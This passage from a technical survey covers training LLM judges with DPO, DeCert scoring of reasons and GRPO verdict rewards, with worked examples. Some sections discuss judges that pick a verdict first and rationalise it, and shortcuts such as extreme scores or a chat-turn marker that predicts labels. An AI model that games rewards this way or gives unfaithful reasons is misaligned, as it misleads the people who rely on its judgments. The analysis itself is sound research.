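The score is positive if the trace has become more likely since training began, and negative if it has become less likely. The constant β sets the scale, and Think-J uses 0.1. The loss for a pair of traces is:

loss = −ln sigmoid(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with s in place of the classifier's score r. It compares traces instead of responses, and the preferred trace is the one whose verdict matches the label. DPO therefore fits a preference classifier over traces. Unlike an ordinary classifier, this one has no separate scoring layer, so training can change a trace's score only by changing how likely the judge is to write that trace.

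The log-ratio comes from the usual objective of reinforcement learning with language models, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. For a reward r, the model that maximises this gives each trace t a probability proportional to π_ref(t) × exp(r(t)/β). Rearranging gives r(t) = β × ln(π(t)/π_ref(t)) plus a constant shared by all traces of the same case. The DPO loss subtracts one trace's score from another's, so the constant cancels.

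Suppose partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen trace and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen trace is then 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected trace is about a third as likely. With β at 0.1, the scores are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3 and the implied probability that the chosen trace is better is 0.57. The loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start, when both log-ratios were zero.

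A probability of 0.95 would require a margin of 3, and therefore a gap of 30 between the log-ratios. Small changes per token can produce a gap this large because log-ratios add up over the tokens of a trace. For example, making every token of a 100-token trace 16% more likely adds about 15 to its log-ratio.

DPO has a weakness that the SFT term is meant to correct. Its loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so log-ratios of −10 and −13 give the same loss of 0.55 as +2 and −1, although the judge has become about 22,000 times less likely to write the good trace. Think-J adds the ordinary SFT loss for the chosen trace:

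total loss = −ln π(chosen) − ln sigmoid(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

The first term rises whenever the chosen trace becomes less likely. Con-J had used the same two terms but gave the SFT term a weight of one millionth.

### What Think-J's offline training achieved

The table shows overall RewardBench scores. The first two rows are for untrained models, which gave their verdicts without reasons, and the rest are for models trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. When the team asked the untrained Llama to write reasons first, its score fell from 68.8 to 58.8.

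| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| SFT on the 707 examples | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| SFT on correct traces only | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| SFT + DPO, pairs from sampling alone | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| DPO without the SFT term, pairs built with the critic | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT + DPO, pairs built with the critic | 83.2 | 83.3 |

The rejected traces made the largest difference. SFT on thousands of correct traces left both judges slightly worse than SFT on the original 707 examples. Adding the rejected traces through DPO raised Llama by 8.4 points and Qwen by 3.5, consistent with what Mahan et al. and Ye et al. had found a year earlier.

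The critic's advantage over plain sampling is smaller, at 2.0 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen. With 2,985 test cases, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the critic probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. For both models, the clearest gain was in reasoning, where Llama rose from 70.1 to 77.2 and Qwen from 76.2 to 80.5. Llama did slightly worse on chat hard.

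Removing the SFT term lowered Llama's score by 2.0 points and Qwen's by 0.8. Llama's largest drop was on Chat Hard, from 73.3 to 63.8. Huang and colleagues suggest that SFT stabilises DPO because it trains the model on each token of the chosen trace.

The team also repeated the procedure, with the improved judge assessing the pairs again and the critic writing new opposing traces. The extra rounds gained nothing on HelpSteer2-Preference, where the Llama judge scored 83.2, 82.5 and 83.2 after one, two and three rounds. On HH-RLHF, its score rose from 77.3 to 78.4 and then 78.9. Huang and colleagues call this a further improvement but acknowledge that repeating the procedure makes the pipeline more cumbersome.

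### Reasons or rationalisations?

A model given the required verdict can write a plausible case for it even if the verdict is wrong. Think-J uses this ability to produce rejected traces, which does little harm because training makes those traces less likely. The chosen traces that the critic writes when the judge has failed are riskier. They cover the harder cases, and the judge may learn from them to write convincing reasons for a verdict that it reaches in some other way.

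Mahan and colleagues found some evidence for this worry. They trained a judge by SFT on reasons that a model had written after seeing the verdict. This judge matched their DPO judge on UltraFeedback but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. The team suspects that the reasons were too unlike the judge's own writing, but the reasons may also have been poor, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

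As Ye and colleagues increased Con-J's training data from 2,000 to 50,000 trace pairs, GPT-4o rated the judge's reasons as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. One test question was how many metres a day soldiers must build to finish a 2,000-metre line. The first answer, 700 metres, contained a subtraction error, and the second, 475 metres, was right. Con-J chose the second answer, but its reasons described both as accurate.

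The DPO loss allows this. The log-probability of a trace is the log-probability of the reasons plus that of the verdict given those reasons, so training can widen the margin by improving either part alone. Dropping traces with wrong verdicts doesn't solve the problem, since flawed critiques with correct verdicts remain.

### DeCert: scoring the reasons before training

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, tackle this problem by scoring the reasons before they choose what to train on. Their method, DeCert, treats a trace as a "decision certificate", an argument that ought to establish its verdict. It needs preference labels but no human critiques. They took about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference and sampled eight traces for each, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, without showing either model the label. Automated checks then gave each trace three scores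 from 0 to 1:

- **Soundness** measures whether the claims are true of the responses and follow from one another. A conclusion is only as reliable as the weakest claim it rests on.
- **Coverage** measures whether the trace deals with the differences that matter. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six of these without seeing any of the traces.
- **Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion has a fixed weight, and a criterion that the trace leaves open counts fully against the verdict.

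For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a trace for the French Revolution pair shows that A is more correct and more complete and that the two answers are equally clear, but omits instruction-following. In the worst case, the omitted criterion counts against the verdict, and the total is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0 − 0.30 = 0.25. Rescaling this from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 gives a decision-support score of 0.63.

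The overall quality score is the cube root of the product of all three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. In one example, the question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Response A correctly gave 6.62 hours, while response B gave about five minutes because of a conversion error. Two traces chose A. One identified the conversion error and scored 0.98, while the other called the five-minute figure factually correct and scored 0.49.

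Sun and colleagues use these scores to select training data, always ranking traces with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. If the eight traces for a pair include both, the best trace becomes an SFT target and also the chosen trace in a DPO pair, with the worst as the rejected one. If all eight verdicts are right, the best and worst traces form a DPO pair only if their quality scores differ by more than 0.25. If all eight are wrong, the team discards the traces. This gave about 10,000 SFT examples and 8,000 DPO pairs, of which about 3,000 contrasted two traces with the same correct verdict. Training consists of SFT followed by DPO, with no online stage.

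On the HelpSteer3 test set, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 73.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.2% to 71.5% for Qwen3-8B. Position-consistent accuracy rose more, from 45.2% to 60.0% for Llama and from 53.6% to 62.9% for Qwen, although training did not include swapped pairs.

A fairer test of the scoring compares these judges with others trained on examples from the same source that were selected only by whether the verdict was right. On RM-Bench, DeCert scored 67.0 with Llama and 76.2 with Qwen, compared with 63.3 and 73.5 for selection by verdict. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, DeCert's position-consistent accuracy was 42.6% with Llama and 52.0% with Qwen, compared with 39.1% and 48.3% for selection by verdict.

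The pairs of traces with the same verdict seem to account for much of this. Adding them to verdict-only training raised position-consistent accuracy on RM-Bench from 46.7% to 52.9%. But the gain depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Replacing the geometric mean with an ordinary average lowered accuracy to 43.0%, which is worse than with no scoring of reasons. Either the choice of pairs matters a great deal, or results vary considerably between training runs.

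The reasons improved as well as the verdicts. The share of traces with a non sequitur fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, but the share with generic claims of correctness without evidence fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%. The most relevant test of whether the judge was merely rationalising used 1,000 pairs in which the team had edited one response to change an important fact. The untrained Llama judge updated its assessment of that fact in 64.5% of cases, and the DeCert judge did so in 88.9%. The figure for Qwen rose from 87.2% to 93.4%. A judge that wrote stock justifications would not respond to the edits like this.

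The scoring is far from reliable. In a test with deliberately damaged traces, the combined score fell noticeably for 89.5% of traces with fabricated evidence and 92.0% with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4% with key points missing. It also fell for about a fifth of traces to which the team had only added true but irrelevant details. The list of important differences is probably the weakest part. On 500 human-annotated cases, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues people had identified, and 32% of the issues it listed matched theirs. GPT-4o found hardly more, though its lists were more precise. A trace can therefore lose coverage points for omitting something trivial, or get full coverage points while omitting something a person would consider decisive.

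Sun and colleagues tested only two models, each with about 8 billion parameters. They also note that better reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict. A judge could still choose a response first and then write a sound argument for it.

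## The online stage: reinforcement learning from right and wrong verdicts

In the online stage, the judge samples its own reasoning traces, and the preference label is enough to check each verdict. This stage therefore needs no reasons written in advance, unlike the offline stage.

Most projects use GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a value model, which is typically as large as the model being trained, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate instead, so it needs no value model.

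### One update, step by step

The judge first writes a group of traces for one preference pair. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled five per pair for J1, and Huang and colleagues sampled eight for Think-J. Suppose the judge writes eight traces for the French Revolution pair and picks response A, the labeled preference, in six of them. Those six traces each earn a reward of 1, and the two in which it picks B earn 0.

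GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the trace did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct trace gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. Some software divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which gives +0.54 and −1.62. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, lists this convention, the group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things that affect the estimate.

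| Correct traces out of 8 | Advantage of each correct trace | Advantage of each wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage. The judge learns nothing from a unanimous group, whether all right or all wrong, because every advantage is zero. (The software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Unanimous groups become more common as the judge improves. A judge that is right 75% of the time on a pair produces a unanimous group of eight about one time in ten. At 95%, two groups in three are unanimous, and the compute used to sample them is wasted.

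Unanimous groups also give some protection against wrong labels. If the French Revolution label were wrong and all eight traces still chose A, every reward would be 0 and the judge would not change. A Bradley–Terry classifier that favored A just as strongly would get an especially large gradient from the same pair. The protection fails if a single trace chooses B, because that trace then gets an advantage of +2.65.

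In the last step, the update makes every token of a trace more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The software usually splits the sampled traces into batches and updates the judge after each one, so the judge soon differs from the version that wrote the traces. GRPO therefore limits how far one set of traces can move it. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the judge sampled it. The objective to maximise is:

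min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 at sampling. The update stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.60 if the trace is correct, and stops lowering it once it falls to 0.40 if the trace is wrong.

Many implementations average this objective over the tokens of each trace, so a longer wrong trace receives a smaller penalty per token. *OR Else* mentions a variant called Dr. GRPO that corrects a bias towards longer responses.

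An optional penalty discourages the judge from drifting away from the reference model, usually the judge as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty for each token is β × (q − ln q − 1), where β sets its strength and q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current judge's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Projects differ in how strongly they apply it. Whitehouse and colleagues set β to 0.01 for their 8-billion-parameter judge and to 0 for the 70-billion one, to encourage exploration. Removing the penalty from the smaller judge lowered its RM-Bench score from 73.4 to 69.8 but changed its scores on five other benchmarks by less than a point.

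### Four judges and their rewards

J1 has the simplest design. It has no offline stage, and its reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Its 22,000 training pairs are all synthetic. About 17,000 use prompts that people typed to chatbots, and 5,000 use maths problems with an incorrect solution as the rejected response.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, gave their judge +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They started from Qwen2.5 chat models and first ran SFT on about 8,700 traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the initial traces but reached the wrong verdict in about a quarter of cases. OpenAI's o3 corrected those, given the faulty trace and the right answer. The team then ran reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs. They prompted the judge to classify each task as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes weighted criteria before comparing the responses, and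 for reasoning, it first solves the problem itself. The reward depends only on the final verdict, not on the classification, criteria or solution.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses the same +1 and −1 rewards but starts from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning traces. These models could reason at length, and the project trained them with reinforcement learning without first giving them examples of judging. The training used about 420,000 preference pairs, including 180,000 built from questions with checkable answers. Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of RM-R1 judges this way, without adding their own SFT stage.

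DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned on hinted and unhinted traces, reads all the candidate responses in one prompt. It writes the principles it will apply and a critique based on them, then scores each response from 1 to 10. A trace earns +1 if the response labelled best scores higher than every other, and −1 otherwise, even if that response ties for first place. When there is only one response, its score must equal the label. For the fine-tuning, the team had dropped cases that the model judged correctly in every unhinted attempt, because they were too easy.

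Standardising makes J1's rewards of 1 and 0 equivalent to RM-R1's +1 and −1, because adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. With six right verdicts out of eight, rewards of +1 and −1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73.

This makes one of J1's experiments hard to interpret. Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts and reported slightly worse results, although only one of these two scores fell. The RM-Bench score dropped from 73.4 to 70.8, while position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 42.0% to 44.9%. If every trace ended in a readable verdict, training with or without the negative reward would give the same updates, so the differences must come from traces without a readable verdict or from ordinary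 variation between training runs. If they come from ordinary variation, gaps of two or three points between other reward designs may too.

### Penalties for bad formatting

Some projects also reward the judge for using the required format, because the software has to find the verdict in the trace. This reward made little difference to J1, which scored 85.7 on RewardBench without it and 85.6 with it. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect either, and suggest that the SFT stage had already taught RM-R1 the format. DeepSeek-GRM uses a larger drift penalty instead of a format reward to keep the format intact.

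The format reward mattered a great deal in Think-J. Huang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right verdict and subtracted 0.5 for a badly formatted trace. Without this deduction, the RewardBench score of their Qwen2.5-32B judge fell from 90.5 to 79.4, and its score on the reasoning category fell from 92.0 to 67.3. Halving the deduction lowered the overall score only to 90.3.

Standardising may explain why the size of the deduction mattered so little. Suppose all eight traces reach the right verdict, but two are badly formatted and earn 0.5 instead of 1. Their advantages are −1.73, the same as if they had chosen the wrong response. A deduction of 0.25 would give the same result. Any deduction is therefore enough to teach the format when the verdicts agree, though its size matters in groups where they differ.

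Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning may be better formatting rather than better judgment. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that 5–10% of their judges' outputs were malformed after SFT, for example because the judge repeated itself without stopping. Reinforcement learning reduced this to less than 1%, and they attribute most of the gain from reinforcement learning to this reduction.

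### Rewards for scores

A right-or-wrong verdict doesn't show how much better one response is, so several projects have the judge produce scores. The pointwise version of J1 is rewarded when its two separate scores are in the right order. Scores of 7.5 and 6.0 receive a reward of 1, but so do scores of 2.0 and 1.9, so the labels don't determine the scale. The reward also depends partly on luck, because a sensible score of 7 for the preferred response receives no reward if the judge happens to give the rejected response an 8.

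Pointwise J1 did well when the test required consistency. Whitehouse and colleagues tested judges on the part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark that contains right and wrong answers to checkable questions. The 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge scored the right answer higher in 53.8% of cases and gave both answers the same score in 9.4%. The best pairwise judge of that size chose the right answer whichever answer came first in 43.9% of cases.

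Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their judge to match a reference score instead. The reference evaluator, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gives each response a whole number from 0 to 9. The judge's reward is:

reward = (81 − (judge's score − reference score)²) / 81

An invalid score earns −1. If the reference score is 7, a judge that gives 7 earns 1, one that gives 6 earns 0.99, and one that gives 0 earns 0.40. A small error lowers the reward only slightly, but standardising magnifies the difference when nothing else varies. If six traces give 7 and two give 6, the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73.

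But if one output is invalid, the update mostly discourages that output and barely distinguishes an exact score from a near miss. For example, with five scores of 7, two of 6 and one invalid output, the advantages are +0.38, +0.36 and −2.65 respectively. This effect would help explain why reinforcement learning improved these judges mainly by fixing their format.

Think-J's judge gives a verdict and a preference strength from 1 to 3, and part of its reward depends on how far that strength is from the labelled one. The printed formula adds more reward for a larger error, presumably because a minus sign is missing. The Qwen2.5-32B judge scored 90.5 with a weight of 0.2 on this term and 89.5 without it, but only 74.8 with a weight of 0.5. If the training code had the same sign error, that could explain the drop at 0.5.

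Huang and colleagues also tried having the judge score both responses on a wider scale and basing a reward on the gap between the scores. The judge learned to give extreme scores such as 0 and 100, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 82.0 on RewardBench, compared with 85.3 without this reward. A wider gap increased the reward whether or not the responses differed much in quality, and the labels contained no absolute scores to correct this tendency.

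### A consistency bonus that cancels out

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that a bonus for reaching the same correct verdict in both response orders, an obvious way to reduce position bias, had almost no effect on training. The judges compared stories written by Reddit users, and the team sampled eight traces for each order of a pair. Each correct trace earned a reward of 1, plus another 1 if the majority verdict was correct in both orders.

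The correct traces in a group therefore all earn the same reward, either 1 or 2, and the wrong ones earn 0. In the French Revolution example, suppose the majority is right in both orders. The six correct traces earn 2 each, so the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866. Each correct trace gets an advantage of (2 − 1.5) / 0.866 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 1.5) / 0.866 = −1.73. The bonus doubles the rewards, the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same apart from a tiny effect of the constant that prevents division by zero.

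GRPO still raised the accuracy of the team's 4-billion-parameter judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, measured against a larger judge's labels. Raychev and colleagues attribute none of this gain to the bonus. The problem is easy to miss because the average reward rises as more pairs qualify for the bonus, so it would have looked healthy throughout training.

Standardising both orders together would not help, because both get the same bonus. Not dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the bonus, but it would only double the updates for pairs the judge already gets right in both orders.

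A better design makes the reward differ between correct traces in the same group. For example, the software could pair each trace with one that judges the same responses in the swapped order, and give both a reward of 1 only if both verdicts are right. A judge that always picks the first response would then get no reward, whereas it would be rewarded half the time if the traces were scored separately. Pairing adds noise because a correct trace may go unrewarded when its partner is wrong, but over many samples the judge still gets the most reward by being right in both orders.

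Whitehouse and colleagues tested rewarding the judge only when it is right in both orders. Compared with rewarding each order separately, this raised position-consistent accuracy on PPE's checkable questions from 39.1% to 43.9% and reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%.

### Repeated rows in Think-J's results

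Huang and colleagues also compared GRPO with PPO and with Reinforce++, another algorithm that needs no value model. They concluded that PPO was clearly worse and that a value model makes training less stable. But several rows in the paper's tables are identical in every category, although they are supposed to describe different experiments:

- For Qwen2.5-7B, the PPO scores are the same as those for SFT on correct traces, with an overall score of 79.8.
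- For Llama-3-8B, GRPO and Reinforce++ have the same scores, with an overall score of 84.1.
- Llama's scores with half the format deduction are the same as its scores after offline training with the critic.
- Llama's scores with a weight of 0.2 on preference strength are the same as its scores with the reward for wider gaps.

Two training runs are very unlikely to agree to one decimal place in all four RewardBench categories, so the repeated rows are probably copying errors, and the paper's ranking of algorithms is weak evidence. Without those rows, the only evidence against PPO is a single Llama run that scored 73.2, and the only usable comparison between GRPO and Reinforce++ is on Qwen, where GRPO leads by 85.3 to 84.5. The finding that removing the format reward lowers scores is more credible, because those scores don't repeat any other row and Llama's also fell, from 84.1 to 80.3. However,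 it still comes from one paper with one run per setting.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

The main weakness of verdict rewards is that they also reward lucky guesses, and a judge that guesses is right half the time. Suppose the judge works out the better response in four of its eight traces and guesses in the other four. On average, two of the guesses will be right, making six correct verdicts, as in the French Revolution example. All six get an advantage of +0.58, including the two lucky guesses. Sampling more traces doesn't help, because the share of lucky guesses stays the same.

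GRPO also gives every token in a trace the same advantage. The French Revolution trace quoted at the start chose A but called both responses factually correct, contradicting the human critique. Rewarding the trace makes that sentence more likely along with the verdict. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, point out that the judge gets no separate credit for choosing the right criteria, and that this matters most on subjective questions, where the criteria can decide the verdict. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of rewards for language models, argues that a model trained this way may learn to guess first and then write a plausible justification, because this is easier and earns the same reward.

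Unsound reasons may be especially common in judges trained this way. *R-Align* (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro check the reasons behind judges' verdicts and calls a right verdict with unsound reasons "spurious correctness". For the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, which was trained only on verdicts, the rate was 59.0% on HelpSteer3 and 36.7% on RewardBench 2. For Qwen3-14B, a smaller general-purpose model, the rates were 40.0% and 20.1%. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the reward alone, and the checker can make mistakes.

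Requiring the right answer in both orders, or offering four responses instead of two, reduces the problem by making the verdict harder to guess. But a judge can still be rewarded for using a bad reason that reliably predicts the label. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in the Skywork preference data they used for RM-R1. In about 30% of the dataset, every rejected response contained a marker that opens a chat turn, and no preferred response did. A judge trained on those pairs could have earned the full reward, with the responses in either order, just by looking for the marker. The team removed the pairs before training.

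## How classifier scores and written critiques feed each other

Some researchers try to improve a Bradley–Terry classifier by adding a written critique to its input before it scores a response. Others use the gap between two classifier scores as an extra label for training a generative judge.

### Critiques as input for a classifier

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained a classifier to write its own critique before scoring. Their model, CLoud, keeps the word-prediction head that developers normally remove and adds a scoring layer beside it. It reads one response, writes a critique, and then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique together. Training has three steps:

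1. Fine-tune a Llama-3 model to reproduce critiques written by the much larger Llama-3.1-405B.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critiques of the same responses, and use these to replace the larger model's.
3. Train the whole network on the new critiques, with the Bradley–Terry loss for the scores and an SFT loss that preserves the ability to write critiques.

On RewardBench, CLoud beat plain classifiers by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 at 70 billion. When the models were used to pick the best of 16 responses, CLoud's picks beat a fixed opponent more often than the classifiers' picks did, by 1.84 points at 8 billion and 0.89 at 70 billion. Some of this gain may come from CLoud's additional training on critiques from the 405B model, since the plain classifiers learned only from that model's preference labels.

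Skipping the second step and training the scoring layer on the larger model's critiques lowered the RewardBench scores by 5.60 and 3.03 points. That left the 8-billion-parameter CLoud about a point worse than the plain classifier. Presumably the scoring layer had learned to rely on better critiques than the small model could write.

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott et al., 2024) uses a separate language model as the critic. The method, which later papers call SynRM, appends the critique to the response and trains a classifier on the combined text. After training, the same critic must still critique every response the classifier scores. The researchers trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs and tested six critics with three starting models.

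The benefit of adding critiques depended on both the critic and the starting model. With GPT-4 Turbo as the critic, the average over RewardBench's four categories rose from 49.7 to 58.0 for a classifier built on Llama-2-7B, and from 56.5 to 68.0 for one built on a 35-billion-parameter Cohere base model. Critiques from a small Llama-2 chat model lowered the Llama classifier's average to 47.0. The third starting model, Command R, had already been trained on a large amount of preference data and scored 69.5 without critiques. Five of the six critics lowered that score by 4 to 8 points, and GPT-4 Turbo raised it by one point.

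The large gains were over a baseline of 49.7, which is no better than guessing, and they shrank as the training data grew. With Command R+ as the critic, classifiers with and without critiques performed about equally well at 200,000 pairs. A classifier trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques still beat one trained on 200,000 pairs without any, and Ye and colleagues conclude that one good critique is equivalent to about 40 ordinary pairs. But GPT-4 Turbo also critiqued the test responses, so this classifier had help from a much stronger model on every test question.

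To test whether the classifier was only repeating its critic's judgment, the team had Command R+ score the responses directly. It got 7% of the reasoning pairs right, compared with 81% for the 35-billion-parameter base classifier that read its critiques. Guessing would get about 50%, so Command R+ probably often gave both responses the same score out of 10, which counted as an error. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the classifier added much to the critic's judgment.

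### The same methods on equal data

Huang and colleagues later trained all three kinds of classifier on the datasets they had used for Think-J, with DeepSeek-R1 as SynRM's critic. The table shows overall RewardBench scores.

| Starting model and training data | Plain classifier | CLoud | SynRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 79.7 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2-Preference | 83.9 | 80.6 | 82.2 |
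| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 79.0 | 77.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 77.3 | 75.6 |

Critiques helped in only two of the eight comparisons, and by at most one point. CLoud's largest loss, with Llama on HelpSteer2-Preference, came from the reasoning category, where it scored 73.7 and the plain classifier scored 91.8. This is surprising, because writing out a check ought to help most with reasoning.

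The difference from the 2024 results may come partly from the starting models. Ankner and colleagues started from base models, while Huang and colleagues started from chat models, which have usually had some preference training already. Critiques had mostly hurt Command R too. Huang and colleagues may also have reproduced CLoud imperfectly. They credit the method to a different paper, and their one-sentence description doesn't make clear whether they trained the scoring layer on the model's own critiques.

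Their explanation is that critiques may add noise. A critique that the classifier writes itself contains no information beyond the prompt, the response and what the model already knows. Writing one can help if it lets the model do something a single pass can't, such as redo a calculation. Otherwise it mainly adds randomness, because the model samples the text and comments on each response without seeing the other.

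Suppose a plain classifier scores response A in the French Revolution pair at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. If A's critique happens to complain that the causes are unranked and B's praises its clear focus, A's score might fall by half a point and B's might rise by half a point. B would then win 0.9 to 0.7.

Averaging the scores from several critiques should remove accidents like this. Ankner and colleagues tried up to 16 critiques per response, but accuracy rose only in the reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points. Within that category, accuracy improved consistently only on problems with solutions of one or two sentences, and it fell after eight critiques on problems with longer solutions. Chance is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem, since averaging can't remove a mistake that the model makes in every critique.

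Another remedy is to discard poor critiques before training. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (2025), the model generates critiques, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model then trains jointly on critiques and scores.

### Score gaps as labels for preference strength

The strength term in Think-J's online reward requires a label for how clearly one response is better, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. HelpSteer2-Preference includes human ratings of strength. For datasets without these ratings, Huang and colleagues recommend fitting a Bradley–Terry classifier to the pairs and using the gap between its scores for the two responses to estimate strength.

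They don't give the cutoffs for turning a gap into a level, so the ones here are invented. Let a gap below 0.5 count as level 1, a gap from 0.5 to 2 as level 2, and anything larger as level 3. If the classifier gives response A 2.0 and response B 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the label becomes "A is better, strength 2". With a weight of 0.2 on strength, the reward for a well-formatted trace is then:

reward = verdict reward − 0.2 × |judge's strength − labelled strength|

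A trace scores 1 if its preference is A with strength 2, 0.8 if it is A with strength 3, and 0 if it is B with strength 2.

The minus sign corrects the printed formula, which would give a reward of 1.2 for exaggerating A's lead and 1 for being exactly right. The README for Huang and colleagues' released code names the reward function but doesn't give its formula, so it doesn't show which sign they used in training.

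Their results don't make a strong case for the strength term. The table shows RewardBench scores after training on HelpSteer2-Preference.

| Weight on strength | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5 | 85.3 | 84.1 |
| 0.2 | 90.5 | 84.5 | 81.3 |
| 0.5 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 73.7 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the 32-billion-parameter judge is capable enough to learn how strength relates to the verdict, and that the extra task confuses smaller judges. But a one-point gain from a single run could easily be chance. The Llama column appears in the preprint but not the published version, and its 81.3 is unreliable because it comes from one of the repeated rows described earlier.

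The collapse at a weight of 0.5 occurs because the judge can gain as much from the strength rating as from choosing the better response, whichever sign the code used. With a minus sign, a right verdict that is two levels off in strength earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong verdict with the right strength. With a plus sign, a wrong verdict that is two levels off earns 1, the same as a perfect answer.

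The formula also compares preference strengths without considering which response the judge prefers. Suppose A is labeled much better. If the difference in strength is multiplied by −0.2, a judge that calls B much better gets 0, while one that calls B slightly better gets −0.4, so the more confident mistake is penalized less. A single scale from −3 (B much better) to 3 (A much better) would avoid this.

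All these experiments used human strength ratings, so they don't test labels made by a classifier. For HH-RLHF, the README points to a version with strength labels, which appears to come from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. In that paper, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) computed strength from classifier scores. But Huang and colleagues don't compare judges trained on HH-RLHF with and without the strength term.

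Apparently no one has tested whether preference strength labels made by a classifier improve a generative judge. The closest tests train classifiers instead. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) estimates preference strength from a reward model's confidence and adds it to the training of another reward model. *ResponseRank* (2025) compares several human signals of strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. A classifier trained with annotator agreement as the signal matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry result on RewardBench with about 30% fewer pairs, but annotators' decision time was a poor signal.

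### Score gaps as a measure of label quality

The same gap between scores can help find bad labels. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, trained ten classifiers on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different order. For each pair, they took the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score and averaged it across the classifiers. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the classifiers had trained on those labels.

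The team had GPT-4 relabel a validation set to find out what the gaps meant. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, 54.4% of those with a gap near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. In one pair with a gap of 9.16, the user asked for a singer's home address. The preferred response was a refusal, while the rejected one included an address. In a pair with a gap of almost zero, the user asked for a running routine, and both responses were similar questions.

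The team then sorted the training data by gap and trained a new classifier on each tenth. Classifiers trained on the lowest fifth of the data did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next fifth were right about half the time. The rest of the data was useful, but training on the top tenth alone did not give the best results, because its pairs were so easy that the loss soon fell to almost zero and the classifier learned superficial patterns.

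These results led to three remedies:

- **Reversing labels.** Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the lowest fifth made that data useful. The method isn't safe for every pair, since GPT-4 sided with the original label in about one in six of the lowest 500.
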